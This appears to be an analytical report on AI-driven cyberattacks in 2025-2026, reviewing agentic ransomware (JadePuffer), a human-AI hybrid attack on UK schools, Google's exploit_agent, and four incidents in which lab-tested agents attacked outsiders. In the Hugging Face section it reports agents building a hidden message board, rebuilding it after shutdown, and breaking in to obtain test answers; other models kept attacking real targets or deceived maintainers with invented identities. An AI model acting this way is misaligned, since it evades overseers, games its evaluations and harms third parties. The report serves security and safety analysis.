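A gang could already have done this with a translator and enough time. With the model, it needs no translator and less time, but the crime is still theft followed by a threat. The lower cost can change who gets attacked, though. A gang might not hire a Turkish speaker to extort $20,000 from a small firm, but it might target that firm if sorting the files cost a few dollars.

The assessment's main real-world example is the extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. The criminal used Claude Code to do reconnaissance and break into systems. The agent also decided which data to steal, how much to demand and how to word the ransom notes for the greatest pressure. SentinelLabs called the degree of automation impressive, but noted that a well-resourced gang could have managed each step by itself. The campaign did, however, need far fewer people than such a gang would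 have.

Whether AI has transformed attacks depends largely on what counts as a transformation. SentinelLabs was looking for a new category of attack or a capability that attackers had never had, which is a demanding standard. One person doing the work of a whole crew doesn't meet it, although it might harm victims more than a clever new technique would.

SentinelLabs cited the shortage of visible cases as a reason not to talk of a revolution, but it weakens the calmer conclusion too.

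SentinelLabs' most important forecast for the next 12 to 24 months was that the most skilled gangs would move to self-hosted models. That would leave outsiders with even fewer cases to study. SentinelLabs also expected gangs to use AI agents to negotiate with victims in many languages and in whatever tone the gang chose. In mid-2025, the ransomware group Global Group was already advertising an "AI-Assisted Chat" that supposedly tailored its messages to a victim's revenue and past behaviour. Other forecasts included services that would pass a criminal's request to another provider's model when the first refused, and more impostors using the names of famous gangs.

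None of the forecasts included an agent running an intrusion from start to finish, even though the Claude Code case had come close.

### JadePuffer: an agent that lost the key

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware campaign driven entirely by a language model. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) called it "agentic ransomware for automated database extortion".

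*Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, on a server the victim had left exposed to the internet. It collected passwords and keys, looked for other systems it could reach, and got into a production database server. There it encrypted all 1,342 configuration records of a service that other software depended on, and deleted the originals. After one failed login, it produced a working fix in 31 seconds.

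The agent badly botched the ransomware part of the attack, though. It created a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it to anyone, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. Gangs normally want victims to believe that paying will get their files back, since victims otherwise have little reason to pay. The agent also claimed to have backed up data to another machine, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

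Muncaster writes that the aim was apparently mass destruction. It seems at least as likely that the agent mishandled the key, since a demand for money makes little sense in an attack meant only to destroy. Sysdig concluded that an agent can carry out such an attack for an operator with no expertise. The case supports this conclusion for breaking in and wrecking a database, but much less for making money.

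Somebody presumably launched the agent and gave it a goal. Sysdig worked from code it had captured, in which the agent explained its choice of targets as it went along. The code is good evidence of what the agent did, but weaker evidence of what its operator asked for.

The weaknesses were old, and one dated from 2021. Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24 told Muncaster that an agent might do in minutes what takes an experienced operator several hours, and that defenders should mostly keep doing the basics, such as patching quickly. His view is consistent with SentinelLabs' position in 2025.

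### The 3AM attack on British schools

Bitdefender, another security company, investigated an attack in which people seem to have done more of the work. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes how an affiliate of the 3AM gang (a criminal who uses the gang's ransomware) attacked a group of schools in the UK. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*, reports that the attack took place in September 2026 and that the attackers stole financial data. Ofonagoro (2026), in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*, adds that they compromised three networks.

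Bitdefender inferred the use of AI largely from timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed, and tried it again unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, and a complete rewrite for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however much the attacker changed, while moving to a new task took minutes.

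Baciu thinks a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. Some commands also contained the sort of mistake a model makes when it writes from memory. For example, a command for contacting the schools' backup software didn't match the manufacturer's instructions. The model may also have helped link the schools' separate networks so that accounts from one could log in to another. That work involves reading error messages and trying again, but Baciu calls the model's role in it an interpretation rather than a finding.

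Nine retries are not many. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's own machine, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying messages between a chatbot and the schools' network. If a person was doing that, the attacker was not using an agent in the usual sense.

Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker relied mostly on tools that come with Windows, as ransomware crews usually do. Bitdefender had earlier studied about 700,000 incidents and found such tools in 84 percent of the high-severity attacks. This case fits the "accelerator" description better than any other from 2026.

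### Google's "significant threshold"

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described AI much as SentinelLabs had, as a source of "productivity gains" for attackers. Its tone had changed by 16 November, when it published a report subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

The main case is a system that Google named exploit_agent. When a software company releases a security fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Attackers have long done this by hand, hoping to strike before customers install the fix. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that exploit_agent used several AI agents to make this comparison continuously for popular software. The agents then wrote and automatically launched an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Data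 on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as the targets.

Google said this happened "without a human in the loop", but Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that the company placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are compatible if the person sets up the system and then leaves it alone. Russian comments in a configuration file showed where to enter the API keys for "auto-exploitation", so somebody had to install the system and supply it with models, but nobody needed to approve each attack after that.

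Of the 2026 cases, this one most clearly shows that the SentinelLabs assessment is out of date. In December 2025 the researchers wrote that credible reports of LLM-written exploits for newly disclosed flaws were scarce and hard to verify. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the case was the first time her group had identified attackers automating the whole process, from finding a flaw to breaking in.

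SentinelLabs also correctly warned of a flood of AI-written exploits that didn't work, after one such fake caused alarm in December 2025. When developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

Google also counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. The rise is little evidence for or against an effect from exploit_agent, because that system looks for flaws that vendors have already fixed.

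Other attacks suggest that exploit_agent is not an isolated case. In an August campaign against hundreds of organisations, attackers used LLMs to test known flaws in the print management software PaperCut and to compile lists of targets. CyberInsider describes an earlier Google finding that a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google on a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed".

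Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks used no "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed problems much faster and on a much larger scale. Google was promoting its own AI defence product in the same announcement, so it had some reason to stress the speed.

The case partly supports the forecast about self-hosted models, because exploit_agent combined models running on the attackers' own machines with commercial ones. Criminals apparently still found the commercial models worth the risk of losing an account.

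### Four intrusions that no criminal ordered

The criminals in these cases used AI for their own ends. SentinelLabs' main 2026 report on agents, *The Model Is the Malware*, instead examines four incidents, disclosed in July and August, in which agents attacked outsiders during tests that the outsiders had not agreed to take part in. The incidents involved OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, Anthropic's models, a Meta model, and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing.

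The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board, which they rebuilt after OpenAI shut it down. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to get them. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted around two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. HiddenLayer, a company that secures AI systems, reports that Hugging Face detected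 and contained the intrusion and recovered a record of some 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

The Anthropic and Meta incidents happened because Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Three Anthropic models reached three real organisations. One of the models published a malicious package in a public software library, and fifteen systems ran it in the hour before it was removed. When there were signs that the targets were real, one model carried on, another reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and the third stopped. The same mistake let a Meta model break into an outside firm.

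The AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. The agents chose a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and invented identities to trick them into accepting malicious code. They also tried to influence AI coding tools that worked on the project. Human reviewers caught the most serious attempts.

### Why the tools mattered so little

Investigators often link one break-in to another through indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a distinctive program. SentinelLabs argues that this works poorly against agents, because an agent can write a program for one target, throw it away, and write another if a defender blocks it. The researchers compare this with the way human attackers have long used software already on a victim's computer to leave fewer traces. At Hugging Face, the agents controlled the attack through ordinary public websites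 for sharing text and files, so other companies had no attacker's server to block.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed. In SentinelLabs' account, the agents succeeded because they kept going, returned to abandoned leads and eventually combined several unremarkable weaknesses. The researchers had seen something similar when they turned their investigation of fast16, the 2005 sabotage malware, into an eight-stage test for AI models. Every group of models they ran produced sound technical insights, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was the only publicly available model to finish. The successful runs stood out because the models could drop a mistaken conclusion and repair everything that depended on it.

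SentinelLabs therefore wants investigators to look at sequences of actions and ask whose account an agent was using, when it went beyond what that account was supposed to do, and how fast somebody could withdraw the agent's access. This is sensible, though slightly at odds with the lists of file fingerprints at the end of many SentinelLabs reports.

The conclusion that "raising the cost" for attackers is no longer a viable defence goes too far. OpenAI supplied the computing power for hundreds of agents to fail thousands of times, and a criminal would have to buy or steal it. Failed attempts also make an attack easier to detect. JadePuffer's agent wrote explanations of its actions in its code, and the 3AM attacker's scripts labelled their output. Attackers could tell their agents to leave fewer traces, but so far many have not.

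### Misuse and agents out of bounds

It can be hard for a victim to tell a criminal's agent from an AI lab's. When Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, no one had publicly identified OpenAI as the source. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) therefore treated the case as a sign that hackers were moving from AI-assisted to AI-led operations. A second SentinelLabs report, *Agents at Large*, traces the illicit activity of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

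The incidents are strong evidence of what capable models can do with time, tools and weak restraints, but poor evidence of what criminals are doing, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards that a criminal with an ordinary account would still face. Cancelling accounts may stop a criminal, but a developer whose own test escapes needs better containment.

SentinelLabs says that people remain responsible in both situations. A model may pick its methods and even its targets, but someone else chose its objective and what it could access. California's attorney general has taken a similar view and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. In its defence, OpenAI has pointed to the technical report it published about the incident.

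### Has SentinelLabs changed its judgement?

SentinelLabs does not appear to have published a revision of its December 2025 assessment. It has posted the LABScon 2026 keynote, *A Sober Analysis of AI Impact*, whose title suggests similar caution, but a conference talk is not a formal reassessment.

The unit's emphasis has shifted, however. In 2025 it described models as making competent crews faster and helping beginners catch up. In 2026 it wrote that a capable agent "starts absorbing functions" that an operator, a set of tools and a piece of malware used to perform between them. Both statements can be true. The earlier one still describes attackers' techniques well, since the criminals of 2026 mostly used old flaws, published fixes and software that was already on the victim's machines. It is less accurate about how many people an attack requires, because exploit_agent apparently needed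 no one after setup.

SentinelLabs leaves open whether agents can already exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. It calls its four incidents "a small and biased sample" because they all involved organisations that keep detailed logs and had good reason to study how models behave. It expects the most troubling incidents to happen at organisations that can't keep such logs or study model behaviour.
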